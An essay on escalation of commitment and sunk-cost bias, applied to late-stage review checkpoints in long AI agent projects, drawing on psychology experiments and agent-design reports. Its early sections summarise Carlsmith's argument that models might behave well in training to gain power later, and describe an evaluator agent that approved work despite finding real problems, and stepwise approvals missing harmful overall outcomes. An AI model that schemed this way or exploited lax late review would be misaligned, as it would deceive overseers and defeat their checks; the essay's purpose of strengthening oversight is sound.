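# Escalation of commitment and late-stage review of AI agent work

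## Review checkpoints in long agent projects, and what a late reviewer should weigh

Escalation of commitment is persistence with a failing course of action, often by people who have already put a lot of money or effort into it. Management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in investors, managers and public officials. It may also affect people who review the work of AI agents, software systems in which a language model plans and takes actions over many steps. Agents now work on projects that last for hours or days, and somebody has to judge along the way whether the work is good enough to build on. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw late in such a project can reject the work only by throwing some of it away. If that prospect leads reviewers to approve work they would have rejected earlier, late review doesn't protect against such flaws. There is little direct evidence from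 agent projects, and most of what researchers know comes from experiments with students and from the records of banks, companies and governments.

### How agents pass work along

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a sequential design among the common ones for systems of several agents. In this design, agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A *handoff* is the point where one agent's stage ends and its output passes to the next. A *checkpoint* is a review at a handoff, by a person or another model, that can approve the work, send it back or end the project. A checkpoint's *stopping power* is how reliably it rejects work that should be rejected.

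Developers split work this way mainly because models lose track of earlier work. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long project exceeds it. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats a comparison from the AI company Anthropic to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. An Anthropic engineering post, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, adds that some models start wrapping up early as they near what they identify as their context limit. In earlier experiments, Anthropic addressed this by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a written file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

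The post then describes a system of three agents for building whole applications. A planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the code in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on what counts as done, and the sprint fails if its grade on any criterion falls below a fixed threshold. For one project, a tool for making retro video games, the planner laid out 16 features over ten sprints, and the third sprint had 27 test criteria.

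When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out, Anthropic's engineer dropped these checkpoints by removing the sprints and moving the evaluator to the end of the run. This is one developer's experience with one system, but if better models generally lead developers to drop the early reviews, more will depend on the late ones.

### The safety argument for short stages

Another reason to prefer short stages concerns the goals a model acquires in training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether a model might behave well during training to gain power later. A model would do this only if it cared about something beyond the training episode, the stretch of activity whose consequences the training process rewards or penalises. Carlsmith thinks that long episodes, say of a month, make such goals at least somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a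 model trained this way will have more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, and a long-range goal can build on those habits. He acknowledges that a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month ends, and he describes part of his view as a hazy intuition.

Carlsmith uses a toy case to show how people might get long projects done without training models for long-term goals. You want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but you don't know how. Your AI could work out a plan, but it cares only about the reward you give for its immediate suggestion. If you can recognise good next steps, even ones you could not have come up with, the AI's best way to get its reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. He adds in a footnote that such a system may be best thought of as a succession of distinct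 agents, each with a very short horizon.

He lists several grounds for doubt:

- Some tasks may be too hard for people even to check.
- Developers may lack the control over training that they would need to produce a model with only short-term goals.
- Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
- Training long-horizon models directly may simply work better, and he expects that people might well do it anyway.

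In systems like Anthropic's, dividing a project into short stages changes how people use a model but not the goals it acquired in training, which may have involved very long episodes. *Scheming AIs* gives a related warning that anyone who takes comfort from a limited time horizon needs to make sure the limit holds. A staged project gets the benefit of Carlsmith's argument only if the model doing the stages is short-sighted.

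Even if it is, the argument still needs a supervisor who recognises bad steps *and refuses them*, at step nine as much as at step two. If the reviewer approves nearly anything once the project is far along, nothing in the arrangement favours finished work over work that merely looks finished. Carlsmith notes that such a failure would likely produce plans that look good and don't work, which is less alarming than plans aimed at a takeover. Those plans are still bad for whoever relies on them.

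Strict early reviews cannot make up for a lax late one, because some flaws do not exist until the parts come together. In Anthropic's comparison run with a single agent and no evaluator, the game maker looked fine when opened, but the game's characters ignored all input because the code connecting them to the rest of the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with conduct, in which a model's steps could each look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats review as the control point that determines how a coding agent affects software.

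A reviewer can recognise a flaw and still approve the work. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator identified genuine problems, judged them minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions over several rounds before finding its grades reasonable. Anthropic gives no counts and does not compare early sprints with late ones, so this is evidence that the evaluator was generally lenient, but not that accumulated progress made it so. After the rewrites, late review did catch faults. When the system built a music production program, the evaluator at the end of the run found in its first round that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in its second that the record button recorded nothing.

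### Sunk costs and escalation

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) define the *sunk-cost effect* as a greater tendency to continue something after putting money, effort or time into it. They illustrate it with two friends who have tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a contest and wants to stay home, while the other paid twelve dollars for his and insists on going so that the money isn't wasted. He can't recover the twelve dollars either way, so he should consider only whether the game is worth going out in the snow.

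They also tested the effect with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Because prices were assigned at random, a greater love of theatre is unlikely to explain the difference in the first half. The result is modest, though, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test.

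The idea of escalation of commitment goes back to *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played a manager deciding whether to put more resources into an earlier investment. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes a cycle that can develop when people suffer a setback and commit more because doing so might win back the loss. Sunk costs are one possible cause. Others are self-justification (persisting to show that one's own earlier decision was right), the completion effect (persisting because the end is near, whatever the project has cost so far) and outside pressure. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For instance, replacing the reviewer removes the reviewer's need for self-justification but doesn't change how close the project is to completion.

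### When to reject

To say that a reviewer is biased, one needs to know what an unbiased reviewer would do. Let p be the chance that the work contains a serious flaw, and L the loss if that flaw passes. Let R be the *rework cost*: what rejection will cost from now on, in money and delay, after the team keeps whatever it can still use. Approving the work carries an expected loss of p × L. Rejecting it costs R. So the reviewer should reject when

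p × L > R

or, put differently, when p is greater than R/L. That ratio is the rejection threshold. Past spending appears nowhere in it.

The rule assumes that the redone work will be sound, which is doubtful with agents because the same model may well repeat its mistake. If the second attempt has a chance q of an equally serious flaw, the expected loss from rejection is R + q × L, and the threshold rises to q + R/L.

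The rule also leaves out a third option at a checkpoint, ending the project. Let V be the value of a sound finished project, minus the cost of the stages still to come. Approving is worth V − p × L, sending the work back is worth V − R, and stopping is worth zero. A reviewer should end the project only when p × L and R are both larger than V. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, propose a similar set of quantities: the benefits and costs expected from completing a project, and those that would come only from stopping it. They propose that these quantities, as people perceive them, drive actual decisions to recommit. The comparison works as a rule for making such decisions well only if the reviewer counts future costs alone.

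Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious flaw would cost $200,000 if it passed review. Rework would cost $2,000 at an early checkpoint and $20,000 at a late one, so the chance of a serious flaw needed to justify rejection rises from 1% to 10%. A reviewer who sees a 5% chance should therefore reject the work early and approve it late, and neither decision involves bias.

Suppose rejection at the late checkpoint would also discard work that cost $30,000 to produce, and the reviewer mistakenly counts half of that as a further cost of rejecting. (The half is arbitrary, chosen for illustration.) The threshold becomes ($20,000 + $15,000) / $200,000, or 17.5%. Work with a 10% to 17.5% chance of a flaw now passes when it should be sent back. At 15%, for example, the reviewer accepts an expected loss of $30,000 to avoid $20,000 of rework.

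*Salvage*, the part of rejected work that the team can reuse, greatly changes both thresholds. If the team can keep 80% of the work, the rework cost falls to $4,000 and the cost of the discarded work falls to $6,000. The correct threshold is then 2% and the biased one is 3.5%. The table also includes a biased reviewer at the early checkpoint, assuming the work at stake there cost $3,000.

| Checkpoint | Rework cost | Work discarded | Correct threshold | Threshold if the reviewer counts half the discarded work |
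|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $2,000 | $3,000 | 1% | 1.75% |
| Late, nothing kept | $20,000 | $30,000 | 10% | 17.5% |
| Late, 80% kept | $4,000 | $6,000 | 2% | 3.5% |

The bias raises the threshold by the same factor in every row, but the range of wrongly approved work is ten times as wide in the second row as in the first. A reviewer's habit of counting sunk costs can therefore go unnoticed early in a project and cause larger errors later, even if it gets no stronger.

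R is perhaps quite small for real agent work. The whole run that produced the music program took Anthropic's system about four hours and cost $124. If computing were the only cost, repeating the run to avoid a $200,000 loss would be worthwhile once the chance of a flaw reached about 0.06%. Delay, and the time of the people who must review the result again, may cost far more. But a late reviewer who approves doubtful work because redoing it would be too expensive can easily misjudge that future expense by thinking of what the same work would cost in human labour.

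The threshold also depends on L. If the possible flaw is a security hole that could cost $200 million, the late threshold drops to 0.01%, or 0.0175% for the reviewer who counts half the discarded work. Almost any real suspicion exceeds both, so the greater danger with such flaws is that the reviewer underestimates p. Sunk costs may contribute to this error too. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already invested in a project rated its chance of success higher than people who had not.

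### What a low rejection rate can tell

The rule implies that reviewers should ask for stronger grounds before rejecting work late in a project whenever rework has come to take more time and resources. So if the rejection rate falls during a project, that does not prove that anyone is biased.

In a hypothetical project, reviewers see 100 pieces of work at each checkpoint. Of these, 50 have a 0.5% chance of a serious flaw, 30 have a 5% chance, and 20 have a 20% chance. With the thresholds above and no salvage, an unbiased early reviewer rejects 50 pieces and an unbiased late reviewer rejects 20. The biased late reviewer, with a threshold of 17.5%, also rejects 20. The unbiased rejection rate falls by more than half for good reasons, and because the biased late reviewer has the same rate, the rate can't be used to detect the bias. In a real project, earlier checkpoints would also have caught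 some of the bad work, which lowers the late rate further.

This matters for how organisations audit their reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify what an agent does, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate is a reason to look at the individual decisions and ask what the reviewer believed about p, L and R at the time, but it does not prove rubber-stamping. A proper test for a sunk-cost effect would compare decisions in which those three quantities are the same and only past spending differs. An experimenter can arrange that, but in real project records past spending and rework cost tend to rise together, which makes them difficult to separate.

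### Funding a project and accepting a piece of work

Most of the classic experiments pose a different choice from the one an agent's reviewer faces. In the best-known question from Arkes and Blumer, the reader is president of an airline that has invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a radar-invisible plane that is faster and more economical. The reader must choose between spending the last 10% of the research funds to finish the project and stopping to save that money.

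At a typical checkpoint, the reviewer chooses whether to accept the work or send it back. Accepting it requires no further work now, while sending it back means more computing, more delay and another review. In the plane question, a sunk-cost effect has to outweigh the expense of continuing, but at the checkpoint it favours the option that already takes less time and effort. This might make wrong approvals more common than the experiments suggest. It certainly makes them harder to diagnose, because a reviewer who approves the work may be influenced by past spending, may be tired, or may have weighed the burden of rework correctly.

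Sending work back also keeps a project going. A manager who cannot bear to give up a doomed project might reject versions and pay for new ones indefinitely, so escalation of commitment would show up as *too many* rejections. A team can also discard most of its work without abandoning the project. In one of Anthropic's design experiments, an agent spent nine rounds refining a dark-themed web page for a fictional Dutch museum. On the tenth, it scrapped the design and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Its instructions were to choose after each evaluation between refining the design and changing direction, and unlike the president of the airline company, it could start again with few resources.

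Agent projects sometimes present a true fund-or-stop choice, for instance when the work has failed several reviews and somebody must decide whether to pay for another round. The classic experiments apply almost directly to that decision, but by analogy to an ordinary checkpoint. They are good evidence that past spending can sway a present decision, but they do not measure how strong that influence is when giving in to it is also the easier option.

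## The nearly finished aeroplane: money already spent or nearness to the end

Of the 48 students who answered Arkes and Blumer's question about the radar-invisible plane, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last of the research funds on finishing it, although a rival was already selling a better one. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had not yet spent anything on the plane, and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of research funds to develop one. A rival was again already selling a better plane, and 10 of the 60 students (17%) chose to spend the money.

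The second group may have assumed that a $1 million plane would be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the question with $10 million instead. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. In another version, the half-built plane belonged to "Acme Airlines" and readers gave their opinion as outsiders. When asked about finishing the plane, 37 of 58 readers (64%) said yes. In a separate group asked about starting one from scratch, 2 of 37 (5%) did.

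This last pair puts participants in a position like that of a reviewer who did not commission the project. Arkes and Blumer took the fall from 85% to 64% as a sign that personal involvement strengthens the sunk-cost effect. But willingness to start a new plane fell too, so the gap between the two versions shrank only from 69 to 58 percentage points. Varying involvement in another story made no difference, and they drew no firm conclusion.

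### Two things that rise together

Unlike the other company, the company with the nearly finished plane has spent a lot of money and is close to finishing. Either difference could explain the 85%, and we can't separate their effects with this question.

Some of Arkes and Blumer's other questions avoid this problem because nothing in them is nearing completion. In one, you have cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and you can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. Past spending swayed about a quarter of them, but because the dinners were identical, choosing the $5 one left them no worse off.

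In another question, you have paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that you expect to enjoy more, and both fall on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In a later version, both trips were prizes, so nobody had paid anything, and 44 of 86 students still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treat this version as a test of personal involvement, but it also works as a control group. Compared with that control, the ski question is weak evidence for a sunk-cost effect, because students chose the more expensive trip about as often when they had spent nothing. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

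In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) tried to separate the effect of money spent from the effect of share completed. They asked 582 business students to imagine being the president of a company that had budgeted $10 million for a sonar-scrambling material. Students read that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and that the work was 10%, 50% or 90% complete, in every combination, though some were not given one or both figures. Each student rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to authorise the next $1 million.

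The average rating rose with completion, from 60 to 64 to 72. For the three levels of spending, it was 62, 68 and 65, differences that could easily be due to chance. The completion effect did not depend on whether a competitor's product was better or worse, so it seems to occur even when a project isn't failing.

One result did look like a sunk-cost effect. When asked about committing *all* the remaining money, students averaged 60 if the company had spent $9 million and 37 if it had spent $1 million. But the budget was fixed at $10 million, so the first group was committing $1 million and the second $9 million.

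Conlon and Garland removed this difference in a second experiment, which used the aeroplane story and 226 students. In the versions that mentioned a budget, $9 million remained whether the company had spent $1 million out of $10 million or $9 million out of $18 million. The apparent sunk-cost effect disappeared and the completion effect remained. The table gives the average ratings for the next $1 million. Its third column, which was not in the story, is an extrapolation of what the rest of the plane would cost if progress continued at the same price.

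| Already spent | Share complete | Implied cost to finish | Likelihood of authorising the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40 |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39 |
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59 |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58 |

For the students who read about a budget, the experiment fixed the money left in it but not the cost of finishing. A plane that is 90% complete needs less work to finish than one that is 10% complete, so some of the 19-point difference may reflect sensible judgment.

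Yet the students don't seem to have estimated future costs carefully. The implied cost to finish differs by a factor of nine between the first two rows, and in the second it far exceeds the budget, but the ratings are almost the same. The simplest explanation is that students responded to the percentage itself. Those who read that $9 million had been spent may also have been swayed by that spending but put off by how expensive the project was, so that the two effects cancelled out. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an influence of past spending, and Conlon and Garland don't claim that it does. They concede that spending most of the budget on a tenth of the work might suggest woeful mismanagement.

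Their own explanation is that finishing replaces making money as the goal, and that people become more motivated as they get nearer to a goal. Garland and Conlon (1998) extended the criticism to most real-life case studies of escalation, in which spending and progress also rise together. In a 2009 dissertation, Ting added that high sunk costs tend to come with hidden information about payoffs, so what looks like escalation may partly be a search for information.

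Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, proposed that sunk costs and the need to complete a project affect decisions both separately and in combination, and interpreted the responses of 340 participants as support. Conlon and Garland had found no significant interaction between the two. Hiding a project's past costs from a reviewer should help if Moon is right, but would achieve little if Conlon and Garland are.

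### How large the effect is

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled studies that varied how much money people had sunk. They found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. (Their abstract counts 98 effect sizes and their results 100.) The average was 0.58 for decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project, but the difference could be due to chance.

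An effect of 0.44 is moderate. If you picked one person at random from a group with more money sunk and one from a group with less, the first would be more willing to continue about 62% of the time. The original aeroplane result is the best-known demonstration of the sunk-cost effect, but it is about 1.9 when converted to the same scale with a standard formula. That is roughly four times as large, so the result is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

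The pooled figure doesn't settle the argument about completion. Roth and colleagues warn that the net effects they combined may include influences other than sunk costs, especially in studies of continuing a project. Some of the 0.44 may therefore be a completion effect. But studies that left confounding factors uncontrolled reported somewhat smaller effects than studies that controlled them, and we would expect larger ones if completion was inflating the results. That difference was only marginally significant, and the comparison covered confounding factors in general, not completion specifically.

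They also found that, in decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment. Many agent projects last only hours, so the effect may be weaker in them. Familiarity with economic decision-making did not significantly reduce the effect, which suggests that explaining sunk costs to reviewers won't help much. However, there is very little evidence on experienced professionals, because only three samples were of people who were familiar with such decisions and were not students.

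Wang's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* reports a large effect across 20 experiments, and a stronger one for IT projects. IT projects are closer to the work agents do, but the participants were deciding whether to keep funding a software project and were not asked to judge the software itself.

*Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2004) tested for the effect with a computer game in which players dig for treasure on an island or pay to move to another. The price of moving varies, and a player who honours sunk costs should stay longer on an island that cost more to reach. Across nine variations of the game, the effect was "surprisingly small and erratic". The comparison is useful because the game varies the money already spent without telling players that a project is 90% complete.

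An essay by the writer Gwern, *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, suggests that sunk-cost effects shrink when people can learn from results, and cites the treasure game as an example. Project reviewers often have less chance to learn. If they approve flawed work and the flaw appears months later or in another department, they may never hear of it.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) addresses a broader question than Roth and colleagues did, comparing the many causes that researchers have proposed for escalation of commitment. Gwern's essay concludes from this meta-analysis that escalation is several behaviours, some more rational than others, ranging from protecting one's image to lacking information or options. More awareness of sunk costs would not fix all of these.

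### When finishing is the sensible choice

If most of a project is done, little remains to be paid for and the whole benefit is still to come. That is a good reason to continue, and it doesn't depend on the money already spent. Biologists had a similar dispute about why some animals favour their older offspring. One explanation was that parents protect what they have already invested. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts the reply by Dawkins and Carlisle that older offspring need less *future* care.

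An experiment with mice distinguished between the two explanations. Experimenters let some mothers raise eight pups, then removed four shortly before a male intruder arrived. These mothers defended their litters no more fiercely than mothers who had only ever had four, and less fiercely than mothers who still had eight. Their defence depended on the size of the current litter rather than on past effort.

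The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon make a more general argument in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2007), which Gwern's essay quotes at length. They argue that the amount already invested in a project is often evidence of how much more it needs. In their model, past investment is irrelevant to a rational decision only if the chance of success is the same in every round.

Suppose a job takes between one and ten rounds of work, with every number equally likely. At the start, there is a 10% chance that the next round will finish it. After nine unsuccessful rounds, the next is certain to finish it, so quitting would be foolish. Now suppose instead that half of all jobs can never be finished, and the rest have a 50% chance of being finished in each round. The chance that the next round finishes the job starts at 25% and falls below 6% after three failures. The failed rounds are informative in both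 cases, but in the second they are a reason to stop. An agent that has failed the same test several times may well be in the second situation.

A lower remaining cost can't explain the aeroplane answers, because the next expense is about $1 million in both versions. The nearly finished plane might have a better chance of success, though. When Arkes and Blumer asked two further groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average was 41% when money had already been spent and 34% when it hadn't. They call the higher figure inflated. Some of the difference may be justified, since a plane that mostly exists is more likely to work than one that nobody has started. But a seven-point difference can hardly account for the 69-point gap in decisions to spend.

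Researchers can also mistake sensible persistence for bias. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, presented a troubled project to 482 people, most with project experience. The original plan was to spend $25 million for a 30% return, which made the finished project worth $32.5 million, but the expected cost had risen to $33.5 million. Stopping would free the unspent money and recover about half of what the company had already spent, in equipment and material. Five groups saw the project at different stages, with more money spent and more work done at each later stage. Across all groups, 64% of participants chose to continue.

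Meyer describes the project as clearly failing and attributes the decision to continue to optimism. The project does lose $1 million overall, but that figure includes the money already spent. The next table excludes that money and counts only what continuing would still cost the company, including the salvage it would give up.

| Spent so far | Still to spend | Salvage given up | Return on what is still at stake |
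|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $28.5 million | $2.5 million | 5% |
| $10 million | $23.5 million | $5 million | 14% |
| $15 million | $18.5 million | $7.5 million | 25% |
| $20 million | $13.5 million | $10 million | 38% |
| $27.5 million | $6 million | $14 million | 63% |

Continuing makes money at every point. If the company could earn 30% on another project instead, it should stop at the first three points and continue at the last two. Many of the participants who continued may therefore have been right, even if their reasons were poor. (They tended to agree that the project would bring benefits for which the description gave no evidence.)

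So a greater willingness to continue late in a project is evidence of bias only in cases where finishing doesn't pay. One experiment created such cases, giving participants sales-price information and holding them accountable for their recommendations. They often recommended finishing a nearly complete project even when this was economically unwise. The amount already spent had almost no effect on their recommendations.

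### A reviewer at stage nine of ten

The argument for finishing a nearly complete project applies only partly to a checkpoint, because a reviewer who sends stage nine back does not end the project. Having only one stage left is therefore a weak reason to approve doubtful work.

The reviewer might find the same doubtful piece of work in two agent projects, both at stage nine of ten and with the same rework cost, though one has cost $200 so far and the other $20,000. The reviewer will be more lenient with the expensive project if sunk costs drive the decision, but will treat the two alike if nearness to the end does.

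Now suppose the cost stays at $200 and only the label changes, so that one reviewer sees "stage 9 of 10" and another sees "stage 9 of 30". A completion effect would make the first reviewer more likely to approve, while a sunk-cost effect would produce no difference between them. A reviewer who weighs only future consequences would ignore both the amount spent and the label, but would become stricter on learning that the rework was cheap.

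Agent work can be very cheap, as with the $124 music program. If money already spent were the main influence, reviewers of many agent projects would have little reason to be lenient (unless they thought of what the same work would have cost in human labour). If nearness to the end were the main influence, a progress label could sway the reviewer of even a project that cost almost nothing. Conlon and Garland's results make this the more worrying possibility. Their students were deciding whether to spend, though, so applying the results to approval is an inference. It seems plausible because approving stage nine, unlike rejecting it, brings the end closer.

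Nearness to the end could also affect how reviewers judge the work itself. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students whose project was 90% complete rated the competitor as less of a threat (58) than students whose project was 10% complete did (67). If something similar happens at a checkpoint, the reviewer will underestimate the chance of a flaw and approve the work without feeling any conflict. The second experiment found no such significant difference, so this is only a possibility.

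A late reviewer has one legitimate reason for confidence: the work has passed eight earlier reviews. How much confidence this justifies depends on how good those reviews were. Suppose the project began with a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, that any such flaw was visible from the first stage, and that sound work always passes. If each review had an independent 20% chance of catching the flaw, eight approvals reduce the probability of a flaw to about 4%. If each had only a 2% chance, the probability is still almost 18%.

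## Reviewers who inherit someone else's investment

The person who reviews stage nine often had no part in starting the project, and so has no earlier decision to defend. If people escalate mainly to justify themselves, bringing in a new reviewer at each handoff should prevent most escalation. The self-justification explanation comes from Staw's 1976 experiment with business students.

### Two divisions of one company

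Each student imagined being a senior executive of the A & S Company, a fictitious firm with falling earnings. Its directors wanted to invest an extra $10 million in research and development at one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students studied both divisions' sales and profit figures and chose one themselves. Others read that someone else had already chosen one.

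All of them then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years. In one version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other division's losses had grown. In another, the chosen division had kept losing money while the other had recovered. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two in any proportion, and Staw measured commitment by the amount given to the originally chosen division.

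*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the money (about $13 million) after bad results and 46.0% (about $9.2 million) after good ones. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which gives the same task to a language model, says the key finding was that people escalated most when they had both made the decision and seen it go badly.

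Self-justification would explain this, since investing more lets people put off admitting that they chose badly. A new executive has no such motive. Many researchers therefore advised organisations to have one person make the first decision and another make the next, as happens when a bank's loan officer leaves and a successor takes over the loans.

The figures don't show that anyone decided badly, though. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to tell which division would earn more from new investment, so a reasonable person could defend either choice. A division that keeps losing money may be the one that most needs new products. The experiment is evidence that responsibility for an earlier decision changes the next one, but it doesn't show whether the new executive decides better.

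### Repeating the experiment

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Armstrong and colleagues describe a replication by Singer and Singer in which 96 people made the first choice and saw it do badly. They gave it 46% of the new money, compared with 64.8% from Staw's students. Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, changing the decision from research to advertising or product design. Averaged across the seven comparisons, students gave their original choice 54.1% of the money after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

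These results have limited relevance to replacing a reviewer, because everyone in the seven comparisons had made the first choice. The comparisons test whether people invest more after bad news than after good news, not whether a newcomer would have invested less.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), tested both. They gave Staw's story, translated into Polish, to 425 people and analysed the answers of the 365 who had neither rushed nor taken unusually long. Participants invested about as much in the chosen division whether they or somebody else had chosen it, and they gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. Białek and colleagues call the second result consistent with Staw, but the responsible students in his experiment gave more to failing ones. They calculate that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a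 quarter of a standard deviation between two groups.

Białek and colleagues left out one step, in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their first choice in writing. They dropped it because it was not part of the hypothesis and might have improved people's memory of the case. But writing down reasons may also be part of what commits people to a decision, and if so, leaving it out would have weakened the effect they were looking for.

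Experiments with money at stake have given Staw more support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the initial investment. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, participants played a poker-inspired game for real money, and in all three experiments they were more likely to reinvest if they were personally responsible for the earlier decisions. A preregistered replication, in which the researchers filed their plans before collecting data, found partial support for Staw's results (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025)).

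So responsibility probably makes people more persistent, but less dependably than the original figures suggest. The benefit of bringing in a new person may also wear off as they lose their detachment. A catalogue of replications of Staw's experiment lists a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. The catalogue records the outcome as mixed and notes that the first of the paper's two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability".

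### Responsible people also like what they chose

The responsibility effect could also come from what people already believed about the divisions, which would have different implications for choosing a reviewer. People who picked Consumer Products usually did so because they thought it was the better division, and many will still think so five years later. Among people who inherit the choice, some would have picked the same division and others would not.

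Suppose everyone who prefers the chosen division gives it $13 million and everyone who prefers the other one gives it $7 million. If all the people who made the choice still prefer their division, they will average $13 million. If the newcomers are evenly split, they will average $10 million. This produces a responsibility effect of $3 million even though nobody is justifying an earlier choice.

*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) tested this explanation in two experiments. Participants who were responsible for the decision favoured the chosen course more strongly, and responsibility had no further effect once the analysis accounted for their preferences. Participants who had not made the decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

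If they are right, replacing the reviewer helps only when the new reviewer would have chosen differently or has no settled opinion. If an agent project uses an unusual database design that the whole team likes, a team member who takes over the review will probably start out favoring it, as the person who launched the agent did, even with no past decision to protect. Someone who doubted the design from the start would review it more strictly, though perhaps unfairly.

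### Taking the predecessor's side

A newcomer may also identify with the person who made the first decision. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, argue that giving the second decision to someone else works only if the two people have no psychological connection. Otherwise, the newcomer feels the predecessor's failure as partly their own and tries to justify the first decision on the predecessor's behalf. The paper mentions Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, and had 537,000 there near the end of his administration.

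A preprint of the paper reports three experiments. In the first, 55 undergraduates read about BG, a college-aged man who had played the vice president of A & S in an earlier experiment and invested $5 million in Consumer Products. Some were told to imagine what BG had thought and felt as he made the decision, and the rest were told to stay objective. All of them learned that Consumer Products had done worse than the other division, then divided $10 million between the two. Those who took BG's perspective gave Consumer Products $5.29 million on average, compared with $3.87 million from the objective group.

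This difference may have arisen because the instruction to be objective made people stricter than usual, so Gunia and colleagues gave the comparison group no such instruction in the next experiment. They asked 54 undergraduates to write about a day in the life of a young man called NS, and asked some of them to see the world through his eyes. Participants then learned that NS had hired Ken Arnold, whose first big project ran well over time and budget and who also failed to win an important contract. Taking over from NS, they decided on Ken's pay rise (up to 5%) and extra holiday (up to four days). Those who had taken NS's perspective were more generous. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to reviewing an agent, because participants judged the performance of a worker somebody else had picked.

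The last experiment gave participants no information about their predecessor. Its 33 economics students first wrote about either a time they had worked with others or a time they had worked alone, supposedly for a separate study, and then did the same investment task. Writing about teamwork raised the amount invested in the failing division from $3.33 million to $5.45 million, although economics students should know better than most that sunk costs are irrelevant.

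The table's last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported effect sizes assuming that the groups in each experiment were about equal in size.

| Task and source of connection | Students | Connected group | Comparison group | Difference in standard deviations | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, taking BG's perspective | 55 | $5.29 million | $3.87 million | 0.58 | 0.04 to 1.12 |
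| Hiring, taking NS's perspective | 54 | 0.23 (standardised) | −0.23 (standardised) | 0.59 | 0.05 to 1.13 |
| Investment, writing about teamwork | 33 | $5.45 million | $3.33 million | 0.96 | 0.24 to 1.68 |

The samples are very small, and the intervals run from almost nothing to a huge effect. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, the first two experiments would each have had about a 44% chance of a statistically significant result and the third about 28%, so the chance of all three succeeding would have been around 6%. The effect may be larger than that, Gunia and colleagues may have been lucky, or there may have been other experiments that didn't work, and we can't tell which from the results alone.

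The published version has four experiments. Gunia and colleagues added auctions as a setting and shared attributes as a source of connection, and they report that people escalated even when it cost them their own money. They suggest that something as ordinary as working in the same department or having attended the same university could create a connection, and they recommend bringing in true outsiders.

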